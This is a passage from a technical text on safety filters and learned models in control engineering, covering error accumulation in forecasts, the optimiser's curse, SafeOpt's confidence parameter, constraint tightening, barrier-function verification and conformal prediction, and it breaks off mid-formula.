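These methods have advantages over filters. They need no model of the plant, can learn directly from camera images, and scale well. The humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained had 102 state variables, whereas grid-based reachability is limited to about six. Ray and colleagues add that separating the cost from the reward lets the designer state the acceptable level of violations directly, and that a cost for striking a person could carry over from one task to another.

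Constrained training can produce fewer violations than a simple penalty in the reward. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), constrained policy optimization (CPO) did so both during and after training, though it needed more training data. All the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Training also makes a filter less intrusive. If the vehicle's policy has learned to start braking 45 m from the wall, a filter that steps in at 42 m will rarely have to act. Penalizing corrections had the same effect in Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor experiment. When a filter can enforce a limit, it is usually sensible to train the policy to respect that limit and keep the filter as well.

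Training alone can suffice when the requirement is an average, such as a budget for energy use or valve wear, or when each violation is minor and reversible, such as a brief departure from a comfortable room temperature. In both cases, someone still has to measure the violation rate under the intended operating conditions, and measure it again after each retraining. An average of 0.37 violations per episode, the best result in the household tests by Zhang and colleagues, would mean about 370 violations in 1,000 pick-ups. That rate may be tolerable if the robot is nudging a cushion, but not if it is touching a hot stove.

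## How approximate models break a guarantee

A designer who has no plant model can learn one from data and build a filter on it. A surrogate model is an approximate model used in place of the true plant or the true constraint. Surrogates make filters possible for plants that nobody can describe with equations, but the filter's proof applies only to the surrogate, so a command that is safe for the surrogate can still be unsafe for the plant.

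Let Û(x) be the set of commands that the surrogate predicts to be safe in state x, and U(x) the set that are actually safe. The guarantee carries over to the plant if Û(x) lies inside U(x) in every state the plant can reach. Whether it does depends on the direction of the model's errors as well as their size. If a filter assumes 4 m/s² of braking when the brakes deliver 5, it overestimates the stopping distance from 20 m/s by 10 m, and the vehicle does not hit the wall. If the two values are swapped, the filter underestimates the distance by 10 m and starts full braking only 40 m from the wall, so the vehicle hits it at about 8.9 m/s, as calculated earlier.

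Measuring the state again at every step does not prevent this crash. The filter calculates its margin as d − v²/10, and with the weaker brakes that margin shrinks by 0.2 m for every metre travelled. After 10 m the calculated margin is −2 m, so the error is now visible, but the brakes are already fully on.

Testing the model would probably reveal an error this simple. Other errors are small in testing and become large only when a controller uses the model.

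### Errors accumulate over a forecast

A predictive filter forecasts many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. If the forecast is off by e(k) after k steps, then

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

because the model stretches the old error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from an exact measurement, the error after N steps is therefore at most

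ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1)

or Nε if L = 1. *SJEPA* (2026) proves this bound with an extra term, Lᴺ·e(0), for an error in the measured starting state. An older paper, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), derives a similar result for models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single state. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
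|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.43 |

The value of L depends largely on the plant. A room loses heat to its surroundings, so an error in today's temperature fades and L can be below 1. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L as typically above 1 in chaotic systems and in robots that handle objects, where a gripper slightly out of place may miss its object.

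In the braking example, the error can look harmless at first. A model that assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the brakes deliver 4 is off by 5 mm when it predicts the vehicle's position a tenth of a second ahead, which is probably less than the distance sensor's noise. The position error grows with the square of time, so it reaches 8 m after four seconds.

The bound describes the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. Network design also affects how errors grow. In simulated tasks, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that forecast errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups, but that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, consistently prevented this. However, a forecast that stays stable in tests still has no proven error bound.

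Frequent measurement also helps, because it resets the accumulated error. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planners that rely on a world model, a learned model of how a robot's surroundings will change. With 30-step forecasts, the planner succeeded in 36% of episodes without observing real outcomes and in 52% when it observed the outcome after every step. With five-step forecasts, feedback raised success only from 23% to 30%. A safety filter may gain less from feedback than these planners did, because however often it measures, each decision still relies on a forecast that covers the whole stop, which is 40 steps for the vehicle at 20 m/s.

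A model can avoid the recursion by predicting the distant outcome directly. The chiller controller's networks did this by predicting the highest value of each reading over the next 15 minutes, so the controller's errors had causes other than recursion.

### Optimisation selects favourable errors

The bound on accumulated error applies to any fixed sequence of commands, as long as ε is the largest one-step error. In practice, people measure the model's error on test data, and then an optimiser picks the command with the best prediction from many candidates. This favours commands that look better than they are because of the model's errors.

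Suppose 100 candidates are equally good in reality, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The candidate with the best prediction is the one with the most favourable error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives that candidate's average error as σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, where N is the number of candidates. This expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 4.4 for 100,000. Statisticians call the effect the optimiser's curse or, in auctions, the winner's curse.

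The effect can defeat a safety margin. Suppose a chiller plant must keep its water at or below 45 °F, and all 100 candidate commands would produce water at 45.5 °F. The controller should reject them all and hand over to its fallback. Its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 °F, and it accepts a candidate if the prediction plus one standard deviation is at most 45 °F. An unsafe candidate passes only if its prediction is at least 0.9 °F too low, which happens 1.2% of the time. But there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 100 passes, in which case the controller sends an unsafe command.

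Luo and colleagues capped their search at 100,000 candidate commands per step. Similar commands share most of their prediction error, so the effective number of independent candidates was surely far smaller. Even so, a margin adequate for one prediction can be much too small for the command chosen from a large search.

The accumulation of model errors and the planner's selection of trajectories reinforce each other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may assign high value to trajectories that would never succeed in the real environment. In driving, according to *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this is likely to happen when a planner tries to do better than the drivers in its training data. It then has to consider actions that competent drivers seldom take, such as braking later or pulling out earlier. The model has few examples of what follows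 from these actions, so its errors are largest there. Nobody can collect such examples on public roads, so Qu and colleagues staged failures in simulation and trained the model on the consequences.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished errors of this kind from ordinary failures to find a good plan. Their planners scored each candidate by how close its predicted outcome came to an image of the goal. They tested this score on Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it separated successes from failures at 0.94 when applied to real outcomes, but at 0.54 when applied to predicted ones. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

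Jia and colleagues then retrieved demonstrations that started and ended in similar positions and had the robot carry out the average of their movements, without having the model choose among the demonstrations. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose.

Optimisers do not always exploit errors, however. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, one planner failed 20 times, and in 17 of those cases the model correctly ranked a known solution above the recorded candidates, but the search had never tried that solution. When Jia and colleagues degraded the models for this task by lowering their numerical precision, most failures came from wrong scores instead. They explain the difference by comparing σ with the gap between good and bad candidates. When the optimiser chooses among N candidates by their predicted scores, its choice is on average at most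 2σ√(2 ln N) worse than the best candidate, which is about 6σ for 100 candidates. If the gap between good and bad candidates is much larger than that, the optimiser rarely picks a bad one.

These experiments measured task success, but model errors are a bigger problem for a safety filter. A filter that projects unsafe requests onto the edge of the safe set repeatedly outputs commands with no margin between safe and unsafe, so even a small error can make them unsafe.

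Testing a model on data held back from training may give no warning that it will be unreliable in use. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examined scorers that had learned from comparisons which robot behaviour was better, and their held-out results did not predict which would be reliable. One scorer, for a drawer task, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the plans the optimiser proposed had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true ranking. Another had a correlation of 0.08 on its labelled data and 0.66 on the optimiser's proposals.

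One response is to keep the plant where the model has plenty of data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) treats the training data like a safe set. A command may lead to a familiar state from which the plant will inevitably drift into unfamiliar ones, just as a vehicle may not have hit the wall yet but be unable to stop in time. Kang's method therefore scores each command by the highest data density that the plant can stay above from then on, and rejects commands that score too low. In simulation, a one-legged hopping robot fell over when the threshold was too loose and stood still when it was too strict. The score is also learned from data, so it too can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kang reports that a weaker guarantee still holds, depending on the size of the learning errors.

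### Accurate predictions that miss the effect of commands

A model's average error depends on which situations the data contain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the data come from randomly assigned decisions. Even so, none of the predicted benefit of the decision that looks best under this model is real, because the model is wrong where the data are sparse and the optimiser chooses such a point.

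The chiller plant's data came mostly from the rule-based program that had run the plant before. That program always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many of its settings never changed. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on these data often predicted the outcome from the sensor readings alone, without using the commands. Their prediction error was still low because the commands had hardly varied.

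If the water temperature always equaled the chiller's setting, which was 44 °F in 99% of the records and 46 °F in the rest, a model that always predicts 44 °F would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.2 °F. If a controller used this model to enforce a limit of 45 °F, even a setting of 52 °F would pass the check, because the model predicts 44 °F for every setting. The margin for disagreement between networks is unlikely to help, since all of them could learn the same constant from these records.

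Luo and colleagues detected the problem by changing one command at a time in the model's input and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. In their records, for example, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW). A sound model should reproduce both results, but the early versions' predictions did not change in response to such commands. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score as the main criterion for deploying a new model.

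The researchers cut the model's sensor readings from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs that plausibly affected it. This sometimes raised the prediction error, which they accepted because the model now responded to commands. They also stopped training on the old program's records, although there were about ten times as many of these as there were from the learned controller. In the old records, the number of condenser water pumps was so closely tied to other conditions that the model could not learn how the pumps affected energy use. The learned controller had deliberately varied its commands, so its records contained that information.

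The live trials were too short to measure how much each change helped. The sensitivity tests covered only relationships the engineers already understood, and passing them does not bound the error of the temperature forecasts.

### A learned linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used a much simpler surrogate to build a filter. It predicts only the limited quantity c, one step ahead, and assumes that the command affects it linearly:

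c(next) ≈ c(x) + g(x)ᵀu

A small neural network computes the coefficients g(x) from the state. If the limit is c ≤ C, the nearest command that the surrogate considers safe is

u′ = u − λg, with λ = max(0, (gᵀu + c − C)/(gᵀg))

Suppose a room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and each unit of heating adds 0.5 °C. If the policy outputs 3 units, the predicted temperature is 25.5 °C. The formula gives λ = 2 and reduces the heating to 2 units, which lowers the predicted temperature to 25 °C.

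Dalal and colleagues claim that this layer enables learning algorithms to "never violate constraints during learning". They tested it on four simulated tasks. In two of them the policy set the velocity of a ball inside a bounded region, and in the other two it fired the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. For each task, they first trained the surrogate on 1,000 episodes of random commands. With the layer in place, none of the ten training runs on each task had a violation. Policies that were only penalized for approaching the boundary ended a significant share of their episodes in a violation.

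These results show that the layer worked on those tasks, but it does not guarantee that the limit will hold, because the formula does not account for errors in g. Under the register's rule, a limit that relies on such a forecast without an error bound counts as monitored.

The layer can fail even if g is exact, because it checks the limit only one step ahead. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, the distance after a tenth of a second is d − 2 + 0.005u, so braking barely changes it. If the limit is d ≥ 0, the layer allows the vehicle to continue without braking until it is 2 m from the wall. At 1.9 m it requires 20 m/s² of braking, four times the brakes' maximum. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by moving the limits inwards. For example, the ball had to stay 0.1 away from each side of a region one unit wide. For the vehicle, a buffer of 40 m would be enough at 20 m/s but not at higher speeds.

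The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose a ball near a corner must keep both components of its velocity at or below 0.5, and the policy requests (0.9, 0.8). The layer corrects only the larger violation and sends (0.5, 0.8), which still breaks the other limit. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks, where the buffer left room for another correction at the next step. A general projection onto both limits would avoid the problem but take more computation.

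Their experiments also support the lesson from the chiller plant. Training the surrogate on episodes that each repeated a single random command made its predictions more accurate than training it on varied commands, but the safety layer worked less well.

Later evidence on learned filters is less favourable than the results on those four tasks. Oh and colleagues tested a network-based filter on a car-like robot, and it allowed some violations. Like the linear layer, this filter relied on a learned estimate with no proven error bound.

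### Replacing the constant that the proof requires

Some methods have a proof that accounts for the surrogate's error, but the proof requires a number that is hard to obtain. If the programmer substitutes a convenient value, the software still runs, but the guarantee no longer holds. Constrained Policy Optimization similarly loses its bound when approximations replace the exact update.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, is a well-studied example. Engineers use it and its variants to tune settings on a real machine, such as the gains of a quadrotor's controller, without ever trying a dangerous one. Let f(x) be the unknown performance with setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable performance. After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untried setting a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The true value should lie within

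μ(x) ± βσ(x)

SafeOpt tries a setting only if the lower end of this range is at least h, or if the setting is close enough to one that passes, given a known bound on the slope of f.

Safety therefore depends on β. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies to one setting at one moment, and SafeOpt needs a range that holds for all settings in all rounds. The theory gives a valid value of the form

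β = B + (a term for noise and the required confidence)

where B is an upper bound on the norm of f. This norm is a single number that grows with the size of the function and with how rapidly it varies.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, often β = 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. They tested this practice on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theory requires β to exceed 10. With β = 2, the true function left the range somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, although this varied widely between functions.

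They then ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The average across all the functions was 3.95%. Both rates are far too high for a method that engineers choose because a single violation could destroy the machine.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed two repairs. One, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β with a modern version of the formula. On the function with 2,862 failures, it had no failures with the correct norm of 10 and a permitted failure probability of 1%. With a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. A wrong setting for how quickly the function varies also led to violations.

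The other repair, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising settings but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. It relies on a bound L on the slope of f and a bound E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting x, it allows another setting x′ if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose engineers are tuning the distance at which the vehicle starts full braking from 20 m/s, and f is the distance left when it stops. Braking one metre later leaves one metre less, so L = 1. If a test at 50 m leaves a measured 10 m, and the measurement is accurate to within E = 0.5 m, LoSBO allows any starting distance from 40.5 m to 59.5 m. It excludes longer distances, although braking earlier is safer, because the rule uses the steepness of the slope but not its direction. If the brakes vary from run to run, E must cover that variation too.

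The table summarises the results over all 100 functions. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value rose from the threshold towards the best possible value.

| Method | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
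| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

A designer might choose a very large norm bound for safety. With the large bound in the fourth row, more than two thirds of the runs never started because the algorithm could not identify any new setting as safe.

Real-β-SafeOpt leaves open the problem of how to obtain the norm bound. Mathematicians know many ways to express the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into an upper bound. Nor can the bound be estimated from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restate the result for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms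 cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice while their safety depends on this bound.

LoSBO replaces the norm with quantities that an engineer can relate to physics, as in the braking example, but their values must still be correct. If the slope bound is too low, LoSBO can also approve an unsafe setting. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated this bound from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do on a real machine. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in the tests.

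Later work has addressed only part of the criticism. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, allow for measurement noise that the earlier proofs excluded, such as noise with frequent extreme values. They obtain the noise bound by drawing many samples from a noise model, but their safety proof still assumes that the norm is known.

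*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the findings on SafeOpt and states that its own guarantee depends on a valid β, norm bound and noise model. Wang and colleagues used their method to tune six gains of an electric motor's controller and recorded 39 threshold violations over five runs of 100 trials each. In most of these, the motor responded too slowly or overshot its target speed, and none broke the limit that protects the hardware from excessive current. Some may have been due to noise, since a setting just above a threshold can produce a reading below it. Even so, 39 is a lot for a method that is supposed to stay safe throughout a run with high probability. Wang and colleagues recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or model-based safety filters on safety-critical machines.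 They advise against using safe optimisation as the only protection for a drone, which a bad setting could crash.

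## What can be guaranteed with an approximate model

A designer can still make guarantees with an approximate model if they know enough about its error. A worst-case bound on the error can be enough to enforce a safety limit at every step, while a statistical bound only lets the designer state how often the limit will hold.

### Tightening the limits

The simplest remedy, constraint tightening, shrinks the allowed region by the worst-case error. If the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the designer plans for 4 m/s² and requires 50 m of clear road to stop from 20 m/s, rather than 40 m. The guarantee then covers every braking rate in that range, but up to 10 m of road goes unused. It does not cover a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² and the vehicle, braking from 50 m away, would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

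For a filter based on a barrier function h, the margin goes into the barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the plant's next state differs from the model's prediction by at most w_max, and that h changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. The true value of h can then be at most L·w_max below the predicted one, so the filter requires

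h(f̂(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) + L·w_max

where f̂ is the model. This is demanding at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero and some command must raise it by L·w_max in a single step. With h = d − v²/10, full braking keeps the vehicle's h constant but never raises it, so the condition fails for any positive w_max. If the designer defines h with 4 m/s² although the brakes deliver 5, full braking raises h by a quarter of a metre for every metre travelled, or about half a metre per step at 20 m/s. The gain shrinks as the vehicle slows, so the condition still fails near standstill unless the error bound shrinks too.

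He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, derive the margin for a barrier function that is itself learned. Their function Q(x, u) takes a state and a candidate command and is at most zero if the command is safe, so the filter needs no plant model at run time. A second function, q(x), is at most zero on the safe states. Both learn from runs of an expert controller that is already safe from some starting states. Training aims for two inequalities:

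Q(x, expert's command) ≤ βq(x)

q(next state) ≤ Q(x, u)

where β is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The first inequality ensures that at least the expert's command passes the filter in every safe state, and the second that any command that passes leads to another safe state.

Suppose that after training each inequality can fail by at most ε. He and colleagues prove that the plant still respects the original limit g(x) ≤ 0 if the designer makes two changes. The limit used in training becomes

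g(x) + 2ε/(1 − β) ≤ 0

with q(x) at least as large as the left-hand side everywhere, and the filter passes a command if

Q(x, u) ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β)

The second change relaxes the filter, because the learning error could otherwise make the filter reject every command. The proof takes the states with q(x) ≤ 2ε/(1 − β) as the safe set. In any of these states, the expert's command has a Q of at most βq(x) + ε. This is at most (1 + β)ε/(1 − β), the filter's threshold, so the command passes. After any command that passes, q is at most the threshold plus ε, which equals 2ε/(1 − β), so the plant remains in the set.

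He et al. applied this to a simulated vehicle among four round obstacles, with ε = 0.083 and β = 0.1. The formula gives a tightening of 0.184, and they used 0.2. Because the same number tightens every limit, it also narrowed the permitted speed range from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8. With the same ε and β = 0.9, the tightening would be 1.66, which leaves no permitted speed. If a designer already has a valid barrier function and lacks only the model, the required tightening falls to 2βε/(1 − β), or about 0.018 with β = 0.1.

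### Where the error bound comes from

All these formulas assume the error bound, just as SafeOpt assumes its norm bound. The most dependable bounds come from physics. On a level road, for instance, braking deceleration cannot exceed the tyre friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, so brakes that can use all the available grip deliver at least 4 m/s² wherever the coefficient is 0.41 or more. An engineer can list what would break this bound, such as ice, a downhill slope or a failed brake circuit, and exclude those cases from the operating conditions.

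A bound from measurements comes with no such list. If 100 test stops gave braking rates between 4.6 and 5.2 m/s², then 4.6 is the lowest rate anyone observed, and a heavier load or hotter brakes could produce a lower one. To bound the error between measured states, the designer needs to know how fast it can change. If it changes by at most 2 units per unit of state, and the designer accepts an extra error of 0.01 between samples, every state must lie within 0.005 of a sample. This takes 100 samples for one variable with a range of 1, but 100 million for four such variables. The rate of change is also hard to obtain, and He et al. doubt that anyone can find a useful bound on it for an unknown plant.

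The weakest bound uses the model's training data, because training reduces the error at exactly those points, and a flexible network can fit them closely while making larger errors in between. He et al. checked ε = 0.083 on the training samples, then used Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result to all states with high confidence. The inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. But it applies only to independent samples not used in training, and successive states of one run are not independent. Even with suitable samples, it would limit only the share of states in which the conditions fail, whereas the theorem requires them to hold in every state of the safe set.

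The filter still performed well in simulation, although the main comparison used a version learned by trial and error, which the theorem does not cover. From 141 starting states, an unprotected policy respected every limit in 58% of runs, and adding the learned filter raised this to 100%. With another policy, the filter failed in 3.5% of runs. He and colleagues also built a conventional filter on a learned model of the vehicle. The model's mean squared error was only 0.0002, yet the first policy broke a limit in about a fifth of its runs with this filter. They suspect that errors in the model and in the learned barrier function added up. A practical drawback of their own method is that collecting the training data inevitably involves breaking the limits.

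### Testing whether a model is conformant

A designer can also include the error in the model by having it predict a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. For the vehicle, the model might predict that a command of 5 m/s² produces an actual deceleration between 4 and 5.2 m/s². A filter that is safe for every outcome in the set is safe for the plant if the model is conformant, meaning that the plant's actual behavior always falls within the set.

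Conformance testing compares this prediction with recordings. The tester takes a recorded state and the commands that followed, computes the set of states the model considers possible, and checks whether the next recorded state is in that set. After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the vehicle's speed should be between 14.8 and 16 m/s. A recorded speed of 16.3 m/s shows that the model is wrong, and the designer must either widen the deceleration range to include 3.7 m/s² or find and exclude the cause.

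Longer recordings reduce the effect of sensor error on the estimated deceleration. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, two readings a tenth of a second apart determine the deceleration only to within 1 m/s², while readings one second apart determine it to within 0.1 m/s². Testers can enlarge the predicted set by the sensor error to avoid rejecting a good model, but a bad model is then also more likely to pass.

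One recording outside the set refutes conformance, but no number of recordings inside it can prove conformance, because they cover only the conditions in which they were made. If the designer widened the set until it contained every recording, the model is certain to pass on those recordings and needs a test on new ones. If the controller in use during the recordings hardly varied its commands, as at the chiller plant, even a model that leaves out the effect of commands can fit every recording. Test commands should therefore cover everything the new policy might send, including full braking with a heavy load and worn pads.

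A model can also pass easily if it allows a wide range of outcomes. If the vehicle's model allowed any deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s², hardly any recording could contradict it, but a filter that used it could never let the vehicle approach the wall. A test report should therefore give the width of the predicted set along with the pass rate. The same comparison can continue during operation, where a mismatch is a warning that the guarantee no longer applies, but the warning can come too late if the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

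### Proving that a learned barrier function is valid

When the barrier function is a neural network, training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states. A proof has to cover all the states in between, and bound propagation does this by working with whole regions at once. It starts with a range of states and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, through to the network's output. If the lower end of that final range satisfies the condition, the condition holds throughout the region.

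Suppose a tiny network computes

y = 1.2 − max(0, x) − max(0, 1 − x)

and the proof must show that y is positive for every x between 0 and 1. In fact y is always 0.2, but each of the two neurons can reach 1 somewhere in the range, so adding up their separate ranges gives only y ≥ −0.8. Splitting the range into eight equal parts solves the problem, since the two outputs then add up to at most 1.125 in each part and y is at least 0.075. Linear bounds avoid the splitting by keeping track of how each output depends on x. Here they are x and 1 − x, which add up to exactly 1.

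*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends such linear bounds to the network's gradient, because the continuous-time barrier condition depends on the rate of change of h. Its algorithm combines these with bounds on the plant's equations over a region of states. If the pessimistic bounds satisfy the condition, the algorithm has proved it for that region. If even the optimistic bounds violate it at some state, that state is a counterexample and the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

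Shakhesi and colleagues search for counterexamples during training. Their verifier takes the midpoint of a box of states and finds the best command there. If even that command fails, they add the midpoint to the training data as a counterexample and retrain the function. If the command works, the verifier tries to show that it works throughout the box, and splits the box if it cannot. The verifier never accepts an invalid function, but it can reject a valid one because the splitting has to stop at some size.

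Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, look for a part of the state space where an already trained network is valid, rather than requiring it to be valid everywhere. The table compares the three approaches.

| Work | System | Barrier function | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Six benchmarks, including several with 2 state variables and a cart-pole with 4 | Networks of 128 to 512 neurons in two or three hidden layers | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | All six proved over the whole region |
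| Vaisi and colleagues | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Network of 20 neurons in one layer | 9.5 seconds | Proved on part of the safe region |
| Vaisi and colleagues | Bicycle, 3 state variables | Network of 10 neurons in one layer | 18 seconds | Proved on part of the safe region |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | Polynomial system with disturbances, 2 state variables | Quadratic polynomial | 8 minutes, with training | Proved |
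| Shakhesi and colleagues | Cart-pole, 4 state variables | Quadratic polynomial | 12 minutes, with training | Proved |

Vertovec and colleagues also ran dReal, an older solver that handles the nonlinear formulas directly. It took 635 and 1,820 seconds for two networks that bound propagation had verified in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and it timed out on two others. The 100% success rate applies to six networks that the researchers had trained and tuned for the purpose, so it does not measure how often training produces a valid barrier function.

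All these systems are small. The cart-pole in Shakhesi and colleagues' test is even simpler than its four variables suggest, because its limit involves only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and neither depends on the cart's position or speed. Verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables in both their method and that of Vaisi and colleagues. In Vaisi and colleagues' method, it also grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of variables, so doubling the neurons multiplies the time by about 4 for two variables and 64 for six. A proof of this kind is far from feasible for the chiller plant, whose networks use readings from 50 sensors.

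The proof still concerns the modelled dynamics. Vaisi and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the pendulum's equations from 2,000 samples, then proved the barrier function valid for that network combined with one particular learned controller. Applying the result to a real pendulum also requires a bound on the difference between the pendulum and the network, and retraining the controller would require a new proof. Shakhesi and colleagues' result for the polynomial system is easier to apply to a real plant because it allows a disturbance of up to 0.04 at every step. It covers any plant whose next state is always within 0.04 of the model's prediction, which a physical error bound or a conformant model can establish.

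Guarantees about plans have the same limitation. *SAD-Flower*, a motion planner by Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), adjusts the output of a generative model until the planned states and commands satisfy their limits. Huang and colleagues note that the method still works with a learned dynamics model, but that the plan then departs from the real dynamics in proportion to the model's error. A robot following the plan may therefore reach states that were not in it.

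### Conformal prediction

If no worst-case bound is available, conformal prediction can supply one that holds with a chosen probability. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. The designer collects n calibration cases that played no part in training and gives each a score, such as how far the model underestimated the outcome. For a permitted miss rate δ, the designer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

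k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Call this score the quantile, q. The score of a new case will be at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the model predicts a stopping distance of 40 m from 20 m/s, and each of 99 test stops gives an excess, the distance the vehicle needed beyond 40 m. For δ = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest excess is 6 m, the vehicle should start braking 46 m before the point where it must stop, and this will be enough in at least 95% of stops. For δ = 0.01, k is 99, so the margin is the largest excess in the tests. For δ = 0.005, k is 100, so 99 test stops are too few to give a finite margin. A miss rate of one in a million would require 999,999 test stops.

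The rule works because the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. This requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The rule does not require a correct model, although a bad model produces a large q.

The coverage is an average, both over the calibration sets the designer might have collected and over driving situations. With 99 calibration stops and δ = 0.05, roughly one set in ten would give a margin that suffices in fewer than 92% of future stops. If a tenth of stops are on wet roads, a margin could suffice for 99% of dry stops but only 59% of wet ones and still reach 95% overall.

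*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies the method to learned barrier functions and addresses the first kind of averaging. It uses enough calibration states that, with high confidence, a chosen share of states satisfies the bound. Each state's score is the amount by which it violates the barrier condition, and the quantile of these scores becomes a safety margin for retraining the network. In a simulated steering task with 1,000 training samples, 98.8% of runs were safe, compared with 90.5% for a fixed margin. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margin did slightly better, at 99.7% against 99.4%.

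The guarantee by MS and colleagues covers a share of randomly sampled states, while a barrier proof needs the condition to hold in every state the plant visits. The states where the condition fails may well lie near the boundary of the safe set, where a filter that changes commands as little as possible tends to keep the plant. The guarantee also applies only to the network they calibrated, so a retrained network needs new calibration states.

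Feedback causes a more basic difficulty because a controller's commands determine which states come next. The states along a run are therefore not exchangeable, and a new policy produces different states from the calibration policy. For example, if a careful driver made the 99 test stops, the results may not apply to a policy that brakes late and hard and heats the brakes. An optimiser makes this worse by selecting commands that look better than they are because of model errors, so the miss rate for the commands it chooses can be far higher than δ.

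### Filters that adjust their margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops the requirement of exchangeable data by adjusting the margin as the system runs. After each step, the system checks whether the outcome was within the margin and updates the miss rate that it uses to choose the next one:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + λ(δ − miss(t))

Here δ is the target rate, λ is a step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δ(t), which widens the margin, and every other step narrows it slightly. Since δ(t) stays within a limited range, the increases and decreases must nearly balance, which forces the share of misses towards δ. After T steps, the two differ by at most

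(max(δ(1), 1 − δ(1)) + λ)/(λT)

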